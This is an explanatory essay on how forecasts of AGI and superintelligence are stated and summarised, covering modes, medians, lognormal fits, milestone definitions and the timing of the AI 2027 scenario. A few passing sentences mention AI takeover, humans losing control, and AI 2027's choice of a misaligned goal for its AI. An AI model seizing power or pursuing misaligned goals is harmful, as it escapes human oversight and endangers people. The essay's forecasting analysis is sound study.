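# Most likely year or fifty-percent date: making, reading and reporting forecasts of superintelligence

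## What a forecast of superintelligence says

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People have been predicting when it, or AI that merely matches humans, will arrive for decades. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Like most forecasters today, the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, does not commit to one year. It publishes probability distributions, which spread 100% of probability over the possible dates, with more on the likelier ones. In conversation, though, people usually reduce a distribution to something like "AGI in two years".

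That sentence leaves out most of the forecast. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do almost everything a person can do by thinking, but people disagree about what would count. "Two years" could be the most likely date, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, or an average. The speaker may be assuming that no government or company slows the work down. The listener also can't tell whether the speaker sees a 2% or a 30% chance that AGI never arrives.

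Two people can hold the same view of when AGI will arrive but quote different years, because they mean different things by a timeline. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note from April 2026, came out of its author's confusion about such timelines. The author first took them for averages but now thinks most people mean the date by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. A reader replied that they usually think of the single most likely date, which they said tends to make timelines sound shorter.

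Company forecasts can also leave the probability unclear. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attaches to its prediction. Some of the company's wording ("we expect") suggests more than 50%, but not all of it does.

### A probability for every year

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives some kind of AI the following chances of arriving. The numbers are invented.

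| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 14% | 44% |
| 2030 | 10% | 54% |
| 2031 | 8% | 62% |
| 2032 | 6% | 68% |
| 2033–2036 | 12% | 80% |
| 2037–2046 | 10% | 90% |
| 2047–2066 | 5% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | – |

The middle column is the distribution, and the right-hand column is its running total. The cumulative curve is that total plotted against time, so it can rise or stay level but never fall. Here it levels off at 95% because the forecaster assigns a 5% probability to "never".

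The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. (The row for 2033–2036 has 12%, but that is only about 3% a year.) The cumulative chance at the end of 2028 is only 30%, so this forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI will not have arrived by the end of its most likely year.

The median date is the date by which there is a 50% chance that the AI has arrived. The running total is 44% at the start of 2030 and 54% at the end, so it passes 50% about six tenths of the way through the year, in August. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) uses the same definitions of the modal year and the median arrival date.

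The 80% interval runs from the date by which the AI has a 10% chance of having arrived to the date by which it has a 90% chance. Here that is from the end of 2027 to the end of 2046, a span of nineteen years, and there is still a one in five chance that the AI does not arrive within it. Real intervals can be wider. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance only by 2085.

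The mean is the average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability. The possibility of "never" complicates this calculation. If "never" is left out and each arrival is placed in the middle of its period, the nine dated rows contribute 5.7 years to the weighted sum, counted from the start of 2027. Dividing by their total probability of 0.95 gives 6.0 years, which is the start of 2033. This is a conditional mean, the average date if the AI arrives at all.

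The mean also has to include the missing 5%, the probability that superintelligence never arrives. If "never" meant "in a thousand years", this would add 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 years and move the mean to about 2082. If it meant "in a hundred thousand years", it would add 5,000 years. No date is late enough to stand for "never", and the mean grows without limit as the chosen date gets later. One can either treat "never" as a date at infinity, which makes the mean infinite, or give the arrival date no value in those cases, which leaves the mean undefined.

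The median depends only on when the running total passes 50%, so it stays in August 2030 whether the last 5% means the year 3000 or never. There is no median date if the forecaster gives "never" more than half the probability, because the curve then levels off before it reaches 50%. The 80% interval loses its upper end once "never" gets more than 10%. With 12% on "never", for example, the curve levels off at 88%, so there is no 90% date to report.

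Forecasters do not always separate "never" from "very late". In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050, which includes both the chance that it arrives later and the chance that it never does.

### Which event

All of this assumes an event that people could recognise when it happens, and AGI is a poor one. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball was arguing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at least met that definition, while Ajeya Cotra, editor of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, and others disagreed.

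The philosopher Toby Ord does not think such vagueness makes the terms useless. He compares AGI to a layer of cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers in the valley can talk about being in the cloud or above it, and can plan for both. The haze thickens so gradually that none of them can name the step at which they enter the cloud, but they all agree some hours later that they have come out above it.

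A vague threshold matters much more when it is two years away than when it is twenty years away. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that for anyone whose timeline is a few years long, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median. Cotra distinguishes three thresholds for the automation of a field such as AI research. "Adequacy" comes when AI working alone can make any progress at all, however slowly. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the field more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", the field would speed up if the people left. Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Someone with these expectations could truthfully say that AI will do AI research by itself in two, four or five years, depending on the threshold.

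The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term AGI in its forecasts and instead uses a ladder of narrower milestones. The lowest one relevant here is the Automated Coder (AC). The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The project's model uses a stricter test, which requires that the AI, if brought into the company as it is today, be as productive alone as the human coders would be without any AI, using 5% of the company's computing power.

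A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) takes over the rest of the research as well. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than use a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In addition to an AC's abilities, a SAR has research taste, the judgement needed to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) also required a SAR to work faster than the best human researcher and be cheap enough to run in many copies. Its standard was equivalent to the best researchers sped up thirtyfold and thirty times as numerous, so SAR forecasts from early 2025 and late 2026 use different definitions.

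Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work, not only the work done at an AI company. To pass the model's test, it must be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

The top rung is artificial superintelligence (ASI), and "much better than the best humans" gets a number here. The AI Futures Project asks how far the best human stands above the median professional, and requires an ASI to stand twice that distance above the best human. It measures distance in standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of a population. With *s* for a position on that scale:

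*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)]

If the best human in some field is 4 standard deviations above the median, an ASI has to be 12 above it. The definition is exact, but it is hard to imagine how to measure this, because no human population reaches anywhere near 12.

Forecasts for different milestones can give different dates without disagreeing, because they are about different events. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, the host asked Lifland why *AI 2027* has superhuman AI arriving so soon, and Lifland first asked which milestone the host meant. The time between milestones is also uncertain. Lifland's forecast of December 2025 gave a 30% chance that the step from AC to ASI would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three, so an ASI forecast can't be converted into an AC forecast by subtracting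 a fixed number of years. The gap differs even between Lifland and Kokotajlo, who built the model together. Lifland reported on the AI Futures Project's site that Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the step from 1 year to 1.75 years when it uses Lifland's setting for how quickly AI improves at research taste.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research. They dispute the next step, from SAR to TED-AI, because skill in other fields may depend on data that an AI can only collect in the world. If they are right, evidence that AI research is speeding up helps forecast SAR but is of little use for forecasting TED-AI. Tadepalli also describes the project's TED-AI forecast as a prediction of superintelligence, a term the project reserves for the milestone after TED-AI.

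### On what conditions

A forecast can be about what will happen, or about what will happen *if* something else does. The AI Futures Project did not always make clear which kind it was giving. Its *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025) included an "all-things-considered" forecast that allowed for geopolitics and the economy. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had been unclear about this. Their supporting documents implied an adjustment for non-technological slowdowns, but they had not thought much about it, and some of them had been assuming the opposite. Since then, their dates have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that the November 2026 update words as "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

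A forecaster can turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one by weighting each case by its probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development and a 25% chance if somebody does, and that a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% = 53%. Oscar did a real version of this calculation in December 2026, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. A panel of forecasters from the Swift Centre put the chance that deliberate pacing delays TED-AI by a year or more at 19%. Adding the panel's estimates to the project's dates made Oscar's median for TED-AI 7 to 9 months later. The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely however fast AI develops, which is doubtful because very fast development might frighten governments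 into acting, or be over before they could act.

Two forecasts can be meaningfully compared when they share both the event and the condition. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the project's model and got TED-AI in February 2029 "absent any pacing", while the project's median is July 2027. Nearly all of the nineteen-month difference comes from ronbodkin's assumption that AI will be slow to learn whether a good score in an experiment carries over to real usefulness. With the project's faster rate of learning, the variant gives June 2027.

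### Who makes the forecasts

Groups such as the AI Futures Project build explicit models and then adjust the results by judgement. Individuals often rely on judgement alone, and long study does not make them agree. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch forecast when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject, and their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Since all three answered the same question, those gaps reflect real disagreement. In many round-ups, people answer different questions, so gaps between their forecasts may not reflect disagreement. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which has a section headed "Time Until What?", gathered several people's latest views in November 2026, including those of the researcher Paul Christiano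 on a possible AI takeover and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on superintelligence.

Prediction sites pool the guesses of many people. At the end of 2025, combined questions from two of these sites, Metaculus and Manifold, gave a median date of 2030 for AGI. AI companies spoke of earlier dates. The earliest, 2027 and 2028, came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Surveys of AI researchers reach the most experts but give the strangest results. In a 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of every human occupation. A machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is puzzling. Answers also shifted a great deal depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of arrival by a given year or the year matching a given probability. The AI Futures Project concludes that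 most experts have not thought much about the question. The group has an interest in that conclusion because it makes its own forecasts, but the gap is hard to explain any other way.

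## The most likely year and the fifty-percent date

In the invented forecast above, the most likely year came about two years before the median date. The gap can be much wider, and it usually grows with the forecaster's uncertainty.

### How far apart the two can lie

A wait can't be shorter than zero but can be very long, so a symmetrical bell curve describes it badly. The lognormal distribution applies the bell curve to the logarithm of the wait, so it treats errors as ratios. If the median is five years, a wait of more than ten years is as likely as one of less than two and a half. Dwarkesh Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that AGI timelines are "very lognormal", meaning that AGI has a good chance of arriving this decade and a much lower chance per year after that.

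Two numbers fix a lognormal: its median *m* and its spread σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. The other summary numbers follow from them:

- mode = *m* · e^(−σ²)
- mean = *m* · e^(σ²/2)
- 80% interval = *m* · e^(−1.28σ) to *m* · e^(1.28σ)

For a lognormal forecast with a median of 5 years and σ = 1, the mode is 5 × 0.37 ≈ 1.8 years and the mean is 5 × 1.65 ≈ 8.2 years. The 80% interval runs from 1.4 to 18 years. Three people could truthfully quote this forecast as "under two years" (the mode), "five years" (the median) and "eight years" (the mean).

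The chance that the AI has arrived by the mode depends only on σ. On the logarithmic scale, the mode is σ² below the median, which is σ standard deviations, so the chance is Φ(−σ), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. For σ = 1 this is 16%, so the forecaster is 84% confident that the AI will not have arrived by the most likely date.

The next table keeps the median at five years and changes only the spread.

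| σ | Mode (years) | Chance of arrival by the mode | Mean (years) | 80% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 31% | 5.7 | 2.6 to 9.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 16% | 8.2 | 1.4 to 18 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 7% | 15.4 | 0.7 to 34 |

As the forecaster becomes less sure, the mode moves closer to the present. In the last row it is six months away, earlier than the start of the 80% interval. A very early "most likely date" can therefore come from someone who knows very little.

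The two numbers can also move in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project has said that if arrival starts to look later, its authors may become less confident, because the uncertainty spreads over more years in the right tail. If the median rises from 5 to 6 years and σ from 1 to 1.1, the mode falls slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79 years.

### Kokotajlo's forecast of January 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for TED-AI had this lopsided shape. Toby Ord describes it as peaking in 2028 but giving only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030 (December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project), and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo had given a shorter tail in December 2025, with a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, so either his forecast changed within weeks or the two figures measure different things. The January dates are now out of date, because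 in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The 27% and the median determine a lognormal. Counting from January 2026, the median is 5 years away and the end of 2028 is 3 years away. A 27% chance corresponds to a point 0.61 standard deviations below the median, and ln(5/3) = 0.51, so σ = 0.51/0.61 ≈ 0.83. This curve peaks after 2.5 years, in mid-2028, which agrees with Kokotajlo's peak. Ord also calculated how much of Kokotajlo's probability falls in each US presidential term, and those figures can be used to check the curve at later dates.

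| Date | Kokotajlo's chance of arrival by then | Lognormal with σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 27% |
| January 2033 | 63% | 66% |
| January 2037 | 76% | 83% |
| End of 2050 | under 90% | 97% |

The lognormal fits Kokotajlo's forecast well for the first seven years, but after that its cumulative probability is too high. It reaches 90% in mid-2040, at least ten years too early, and leaves only 3% for the years after 2050, to which Kokotajlo gave more than 10%.

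A reply in *What’s a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?* says the lognormal is a good first guess but its tails are too thin, and suggests heavier-tailed curves such as the log-logistic. The log-logistic hardly helps here, since a curve through the same two points reaches 90% in 2041. A gamma distribution, which the research group AI Impacts used for its 2022 survey of AI researchers, reaches 90% even earlier, in late 2037.

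These three curves have the same median because the fit requires it, but their peaks range from mid-2028 to the end of that year. This is a problem for anyone who reads a most likely year off a survey. In a large survey of AI researchers, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The analysts then fitted a continuous curve to each response and combined the curves. The peak depends partly on the type of curve they chose, since no respondent had to name a most likely year.

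Another reply in the same discussion suggests a mixture of lognormals, which fits much better. A mixture with 70% of its weight on a lognormal with a median of 3.8 years and σ = 0.65, and 30% on one with a median of 18 years and σ = 1, gives 26%, 63%, 76% and 89% at the four dates in the table. Its median is within a few weeks of Kokotajlo's. On this mixture, TED-AI is probably a few years away, but there is a 30% chance that the wait is more like two decades. Kokotajlo may not have thought of it that way, and other mixtures would fit too. But a forecaster who gives weight to both a short wait and a long one in this way will produce a long tail that no single lognormal can match.

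### Why the most likely year is fragile

The mode depends on how finely one divides time. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that if a forecast counts as right whenever the outcome falls within a fixed distance of it, the best forecast is the middle of the most likely window twice that distance wide. This point can move as the window widens. For a lognormal, the middle of the most likely window of width *w* is √(mode² + (*w*/2)²). In the five-year example with σ = 1, it is 1.9 years for a one-year window, 3.1 years for a five-year window and 5.3 years for a ten-year window, which is later than the median.

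Kokotajlo's forecast shows the same effect. Its most likely single year was 2028, in the current presidential term. But the most likely term was the next one, at 35%, compared with 28% for the rest of the current one.

The mode also moves if one plots the wait on a logarithmic scale, where the step from one year to two is as long as the step from ten to twenty. The height of the curve then shows probability per doubling of the wait instead of probability per year. A lognormal becomes a symmetrical bell on this scale, with its peak at the median, so the "most likely" wait goes from 1.8 years to 5 although every probability in the forecast is the same. The median does not move, because half the probability still lies on each side of it. As Gneiting notes, such a change of scale leaves all quantiles in place, including the 10% and 90% dates.

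The right scale depends on what counts as a near miss. Gneiting cites research on survival times in medicine which suggests that most people would consider a prediction of two months reasonably accurate if the patient died one to four months later. By that factor-of-two standard, a forecaster with the five-year lognormal should name five years, which has a 51% chance of being right. If the forecast must instead be within one year either way, the best answer is 2.1 years, with a 25% chance of being right.

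It is also hard to reward forecasters for reporting the mode honestly. Statisticians call a summary number "elicitable" if some scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report that number truthfully. The mean and the median are elicitable. Gneiting did not know in 2009 whether the mode was, and Heinrich showed in 2014 that it is not if the forecast may be any continuous distribution. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) recounts Heinrich's result but questions how much it matters for applied work. Rewarding forecasters only for naming the right calendar year does encourage them to report the most likely year, but only because the rule has already set the bin width to one year.

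The mode can carry almost no information when the risk is steady. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance of arrival in the next year if the AI has not arrived yet, is always 10%. The chance of arrival is 10% in the first year, 0.9 × 10% = 9% in the second and 8.1% in the third, so the most likely year is always the next one. The median is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years away. If ten years pass without the AI and the forecaster still holds the same view, the mode will still be the next year and the median will still be 6.6 years away. Both dates will be ten years later than in the first forecast, but this alone doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake.

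Even a rising hazard rate does not always put the mode in the future. If this year's hazard rate is *h*, next year is the likelier of the two only if its own rate is above *h*/(1 − *h*). That threshold is 11.1% after a year at 10%, and 42.9% after a year at 30%. If the rate rises from 30% to 40%, people still waiting after the first year face a higher chance of arrival, but the second year is still less likely than the first, because 40% of the remaining 70% is only 28%.

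Both the mode and the median mislead when a distribution has two peaks. A forecaster might think that today's methods will either succeed soon or fail and leave the field waiting for a new idea, and so put 48% on 2027–2030, 4% on 2031–2039 and 48% on 2040–2051, spread evenly within each period. The most likely years are the first four, at 12% each, but quoting one of them hides the later half of the forecast. The median falls in mid-2035, in the middle of the period the forecaster considers least likely. The median is also unstable, because moving three percentage points from the late peak to the early one puts it in December 2030, and moving three points the other way puts it in March 2040.

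### What the median leaves out

A median can fall on an unremarkable part of the curve even when there is only one peak. Ord makes this complaint about Kokotajlo's forecast, whose only real feature is its peak in 2028. The running total passes 50% at the end of 2030, but nothing else special happens to the curve then. In June 2025, Patel expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, once companies could no longer increase their computing power so quickly. Yet Patel's 50% date for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does was 2032. If the same curve applies to that milestone, the median comes after the years when the milestone is most likely to be reached.

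Listeners also tend to take a median to mean a narrow range around it. Someone who takes "five years" to mean four to six years would have only a 19% chance of being right under the lognormal distribution fitted to Kokotajlo's figures.

The most serious omission is the early end of the distribution. All three forecasts in the first table have a median of five years, but their 10% dates are 2.6 years, 1.4 years and about nine months away. Someone preparing for an early arrival would act very differently in the three cases, but couldn't tell from the median which one applies.

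### Matching the number to the use

Gneiting shows what goes wrong when forecasters report one statistic and are scored as if they had reported another. In a simulation, three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset. The statistician knows how the data are generated and forecasts the true mean each day, while the optimist always says 5 and the pessimist always says 0.05. After 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist has the lowest relative error. The statistician knows the most but loses on absolute error because forecasting the median minimizes the expected absolute error, and the median of this skewed quantity is less than half its mean. A fourth forecaster, who has the same knowledge but reports whichever number minimizes the expected error under each score, has an average absolute error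 of 0.86.

A plan, like a scoring rule, makes some errors worse than others. Suppose that being ready a day too early is as bad as being ready a day too late. Moving the planned date a day later then helps if the AI arrives after that date and hurts if it arrives before, so the best date is the median, where both are equally likely. The median is also the date to use for an even-odds bet, which is how Patel presented the 2032 date, along with 2028 for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish. For comparing forecasters, the median is the better single number because it doesn't depend on the choice of bins or scale.

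**A precaution** needs an earlier date, since being late is usually much worse than being early. If each day late does *k* times as much harm as each day early, the best date is the one by which the chance of arrival is 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 9 that is the 10% date, which is 1.4 years away on the five-year lognormal with σ = 1. With *k* = 99 it is the 1% date, less than six months away. If being late at all would be a disaster, a planner can instead choose an acceptable chance of being late and read off the corresponding date.

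The latest time to start on the safeguard is that date minus the time needed to build it. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10% date was some time in 2027. For anyone who accepted that forecast and would run no more than a 10% risk, it was already too late to start a safeguard that takes two years to build. The mode is a poor substitute for the 10% date, because forecasts with the same median can give a 7% or a 31% chance of arrival by the mode.

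**Planning a long project** requires the whole probability curve. If a project produces all its value at one known time, and is worthless once the AI arrives, its expected value is its ordinary value multiplied by the chance that the AI has not arrived by then. Ord applies this to writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong) about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. Under Kokotajlo's January forecast for TED-AI, the book would keep half its value and an eleven-year project would keep 24%. A planner who assumed a single arrival date, whether 2028 or 2030, would have judged both projects worthless.

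The value of a project with continuing benefits depends even more on the late tail. On the five-year lognormal with σ = 1, a project that brings benefits from year five until the AI arrives has a 50% chance of never bringing any, but on average it brings 4.4 years of them. Like the mean date, this average is not finite if there is any chance that the AI never arrives, so the planner has to cap the benefits at the number of years the project could last even without the AI.

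**A scenario to rehearse** has to be set in a particular year, and the mode is a reasonable choice because no other single year is likelier. Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team saw its year as close to the modal one and wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. One of the scenario's authors has defended using the mode as long as it lies between roughly the 15% and 85% dates and readers know it is the mode. The five-year lognormal with σ = 1 only just meets the first condition, with 16% of its probability before the mode, and the one with σ = 1.5 does not. An organisation that can run two rehearsals could set the other one late. Kokotajlo's January forecast gave a 24% chance that TED-AI would arrive after January 2037, and Ord points out that governments and leading companies may be different by then.

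Choosing the most likely option works less well for the events inside the scenario. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely option will leave it out every month, although it has a 67% chance of happening at least once over three years. The resulting scenario has too few surprises. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more, even though critics could have called each one far-fetched.

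## Why chaining likely steps gives too early a date

Someone who writes a scenario by repeatedly choosing the most likely next event, and the most likely time for it to take, will usually reach the end too soon. Critics have made this objection to *AI 2027*.

### How *AI 2027* came to be set in 2027

In the scenario, published on 3 April 2025, AI agents improve gradually for almost two years. They automate coding in early 2027, which speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows around the end of that year.

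According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell to 2027 in December 2022 and was still there in January 2024, when the team started its first draft. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The main reason Kokotajlo gave was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps that would remain between high benchmark scores and real coding work.

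Lifland's median for AGI was much later throughout, though it fell from 2038 in January 2024 to 2031 by publication. The scenario followed Kokotajlo because the team meant it to represent his view, and Lifland thought giving one person the final say was better than design by committee.

By the time Kokotajlo changed his mind, the draft was nearly finished. Lifland told AXRP that the team could easily adjust the scenario's computing figures at a late stage, but that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Several members of the team, including Alexander, had later medians. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast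 scenario", meaning that events had about a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say in *AI 2027* that they wrote the first period of the story, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on to the end, then scrapped everything and did it again. In an online exchange with Lifland, a reader said they had heard the method explained as repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. The reader pointed out that if each step can take much longer than expected but not much less, this method will underestimate even the most likely date for the whole sequence.

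Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, comparing the method to the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take because they picture every stage going normally. Tariffs on chips, terrorist attacks and wars can disrupt those stages, and the surprises that slow AI down can be bigger than the ones that speed it up. In the story Harms thought most likely, humans lose control at the end of 2027, but Harms's median date was around 2030 or 2031. Forecasts of AGI on Metaculus and Manifold had much the same shape at the time, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

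### Five steps in a row

Suppose superintelligence is five steps away, and the length of each step is lognormal with a median of 1 year and σ = 0.8. Each step then has a mode, or most likely length, of 0.53 years and a mean of 1.38 years. Adding the most likely lengths puts superintelligence 5 × 0.53 ≈ 2.6 years away, while adding the medians puts it 5 years away.

If the steps are independent, both answers are too early. There is no simple formula for the sum of several lognormals, but the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation replaces the sum with the one lognormal that has the same mean and variance. The means of the steps add up to 6.89 years. Because the steps are independent, their variances also add up, and five variances of 1.70 make 8.50. This gives:

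- σ² of the total = ln(1 + 8.50/6.89²) ≈ 0.165
- median of the total = 6.89 · e^(−0.165/2) ≈ 6.3 years
- mode of the total = 6.3 · e^(−0.165) ≈ 5.4 years

The most likely total time is about twice the sum of the steps' most likely durations. There is only about a 1% chance of finishing all five steps within 2.6 years, and about a 28% chance of finishing them within 5 years.

One long delay can outweigh several quick steps. Each step has a 19% chance of taking more than two years, so a writer is right to treat such a delay as unlikely each time. But there is a 66% chance that at least one of the five steps takes that long. Adding steps also makes the distribution of the total more symmetrical, which pulls its mode and median towards its mean of 6.9 years.

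### Whether the steps move together

The result changes if the same thing makes every step fast or slow. In the extreme case, the steps are perfectly correlated and all take equally long. The total is then five times the length of one step, and its mode is 5 × 0.53 ≈ 2.6 years, so adding up the modes does give the correct most likely date. That date is still well before the median of 5 years, and the chance of arrival by then is only 21%.

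The next table uses the same approximation for some cases in between. The correlation is between the logarithms of the steps' lengths. The mean is 6.9 years in every row.

| Correlation between any two steps | Mode of the total (years) | Median of the total (years) | 80% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 to 9.5 |
| 0 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 3.8 to 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 2.5 to 12.6 |
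| 1 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 to 13.9 |

A higher correlation brings the early dates closer and pushes the late ones further away. This matters most to someone preparing for an early arrival, because the 10% date falls from 3.8 years to 1.8 as the correlation rises from 0 to 1.

In AI development the correlation is probably positive. Lifland told AXRP that the time until full coding automation is closely tied to the time from then to superintelligence, since both depend on how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power and research. If coding automation arrives within a year, it can't have needed very much of either, and the later steps may not need much more. Some outside shocks also add to the correlation. For example, a war that cut off the chip supply for a decade would slow every step during that time.

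The AI Futures Project built this link into its December 2025 model. AI research after full automation speeds up at least as sharply as the project had assumed for *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which coding automation arrives in 2027. These figures show how strong the link is in the model, but they are not independent evidence for it, because the project specified some of the correlations itself.

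Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation had the right sign. If coding automation comes late, companies will have built up vast computing power by then, and the methods that first achieve it may use that power inefficiently. Both would leave room for very rapid improvement afterwards, so a long wait for coding automation could be followed by a short wait for superintelligence. This negative correlation would make the total less spread out and move its mode later, as in the first row of the table.

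Lifland's argument seems stronger for arrivals in the next few years, when there is less time for computing power to accumulate. But the steps are unlikely to be perfectly correlated, since writing code, choosing good experiments and mastering other fields are different problems that could each cause a separate delay. If the steps are positively but imperfectly correlated, adding their modes still gives too early a date, though the error is smaller than if they were independent.

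Adjusting each step for its correlation with earlier steps makes the error larger. A first step of 0.53 years is quicker than its median, so the writer should expect a quicker second step too. If the correlation is 0.5, the second step's most likely length falls to 0.45 years. The third falls to 0.40, and the whole story takes 2.1 years, although the most likely total is 3.8. Each conclusion is correct given the one before it, but the writer is treating quick steps chosen for the story as evidence that later steps will be quick.

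### The likeliest path can be unlike all the others

The same problem can affect a story's events as well as its dates. Another reader in the exchange with Lifland gave the example of an image in which each pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black and is otherwise white. The single most likely image is completely black, but the image will almost certainly be about half white.

With 100 pixels, the all-black image has a chance of about 6 in 10³⁰, which is about seven times the chance of any particular image with 49 white pixels. But there are about 10²⁹ images with exactly 49 white pixels, and together they have an 8% chance of appearing. The all-black image is therefore a poor guide to how many white pixels to expect.

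A scenario has this problem when it consists of many small decisions, like the monthly decision to leave out a wild event in Lifland's example. The reader who described the pixels suggested avoiding it by choosing a quantity that matters, such as the number of breakthroughs by a given date, and finding its most likely value. If twenty improvements to AI each have an independent 10% chance of arriving in the next year, the most likely number to arrive is two, although any particular one probably won't arrive.

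Lifland replied that *AI 2027* was not a strict chain of most likely events. He and his co-authors chose what felt most likely at each point, but they also tried to keep the whole trajectory plausible and to avoid a story with no surprises. They thought some algorithmic improvements would probably come before AI could automate coding, so they picked the most likely candidates, even though each had less than a 50% chance of arriving that soon. One was a way for a model to pass its internal states back to itself without converting them into words.

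Lifland and his coauthors treated the AI's goals in a similar way. They thought the AI was more likely than not to be misaligned, but if the possible goals are divided finely enough, "well aligned with what people want" can still be more likely than any specific bad goal. They therefore decided first that the AI would be misaligned and then chose a specific goal for it. Lifland told AXRP that they gave this goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

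Lifland also said that the "mode" was only the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, an earlier and stricter version of the Automated Coder. At publication, most of the authors' modes for that milestone were around 2027 or 2028. The forecast's history supports Lifland, because Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 for over a year before the first draft, so it can't have come from adding up the steps of the story.

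But this defence covers only part of the scenario. *AI 2027* also has superintelligence arriving by about the end of 2027, and a most likely year for the superhuman coder is not necessarily a most likely year for superintelligence. Superintelligence by that date also requires a fast step from coding automation to superintelligence. The project's December 2025 model gave a 38% chance of a step as quick as the median of its earlier takeoff model. The correlation makes a fast step more likely if coding automation comes early, but the reader's objection still applies to the later dates in the story.

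### Running a model on its median inputs

Quantitative models can lead to the same kind of mistake. A model of AI progress has many uncertain inputs, such as how fast computing power will grow or how much AI will speed up research. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for every input, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times to get a distribution of dates. A median-parameter run sets each input to its median and runs the model once, which is quicker and produces a single history that people can follow.

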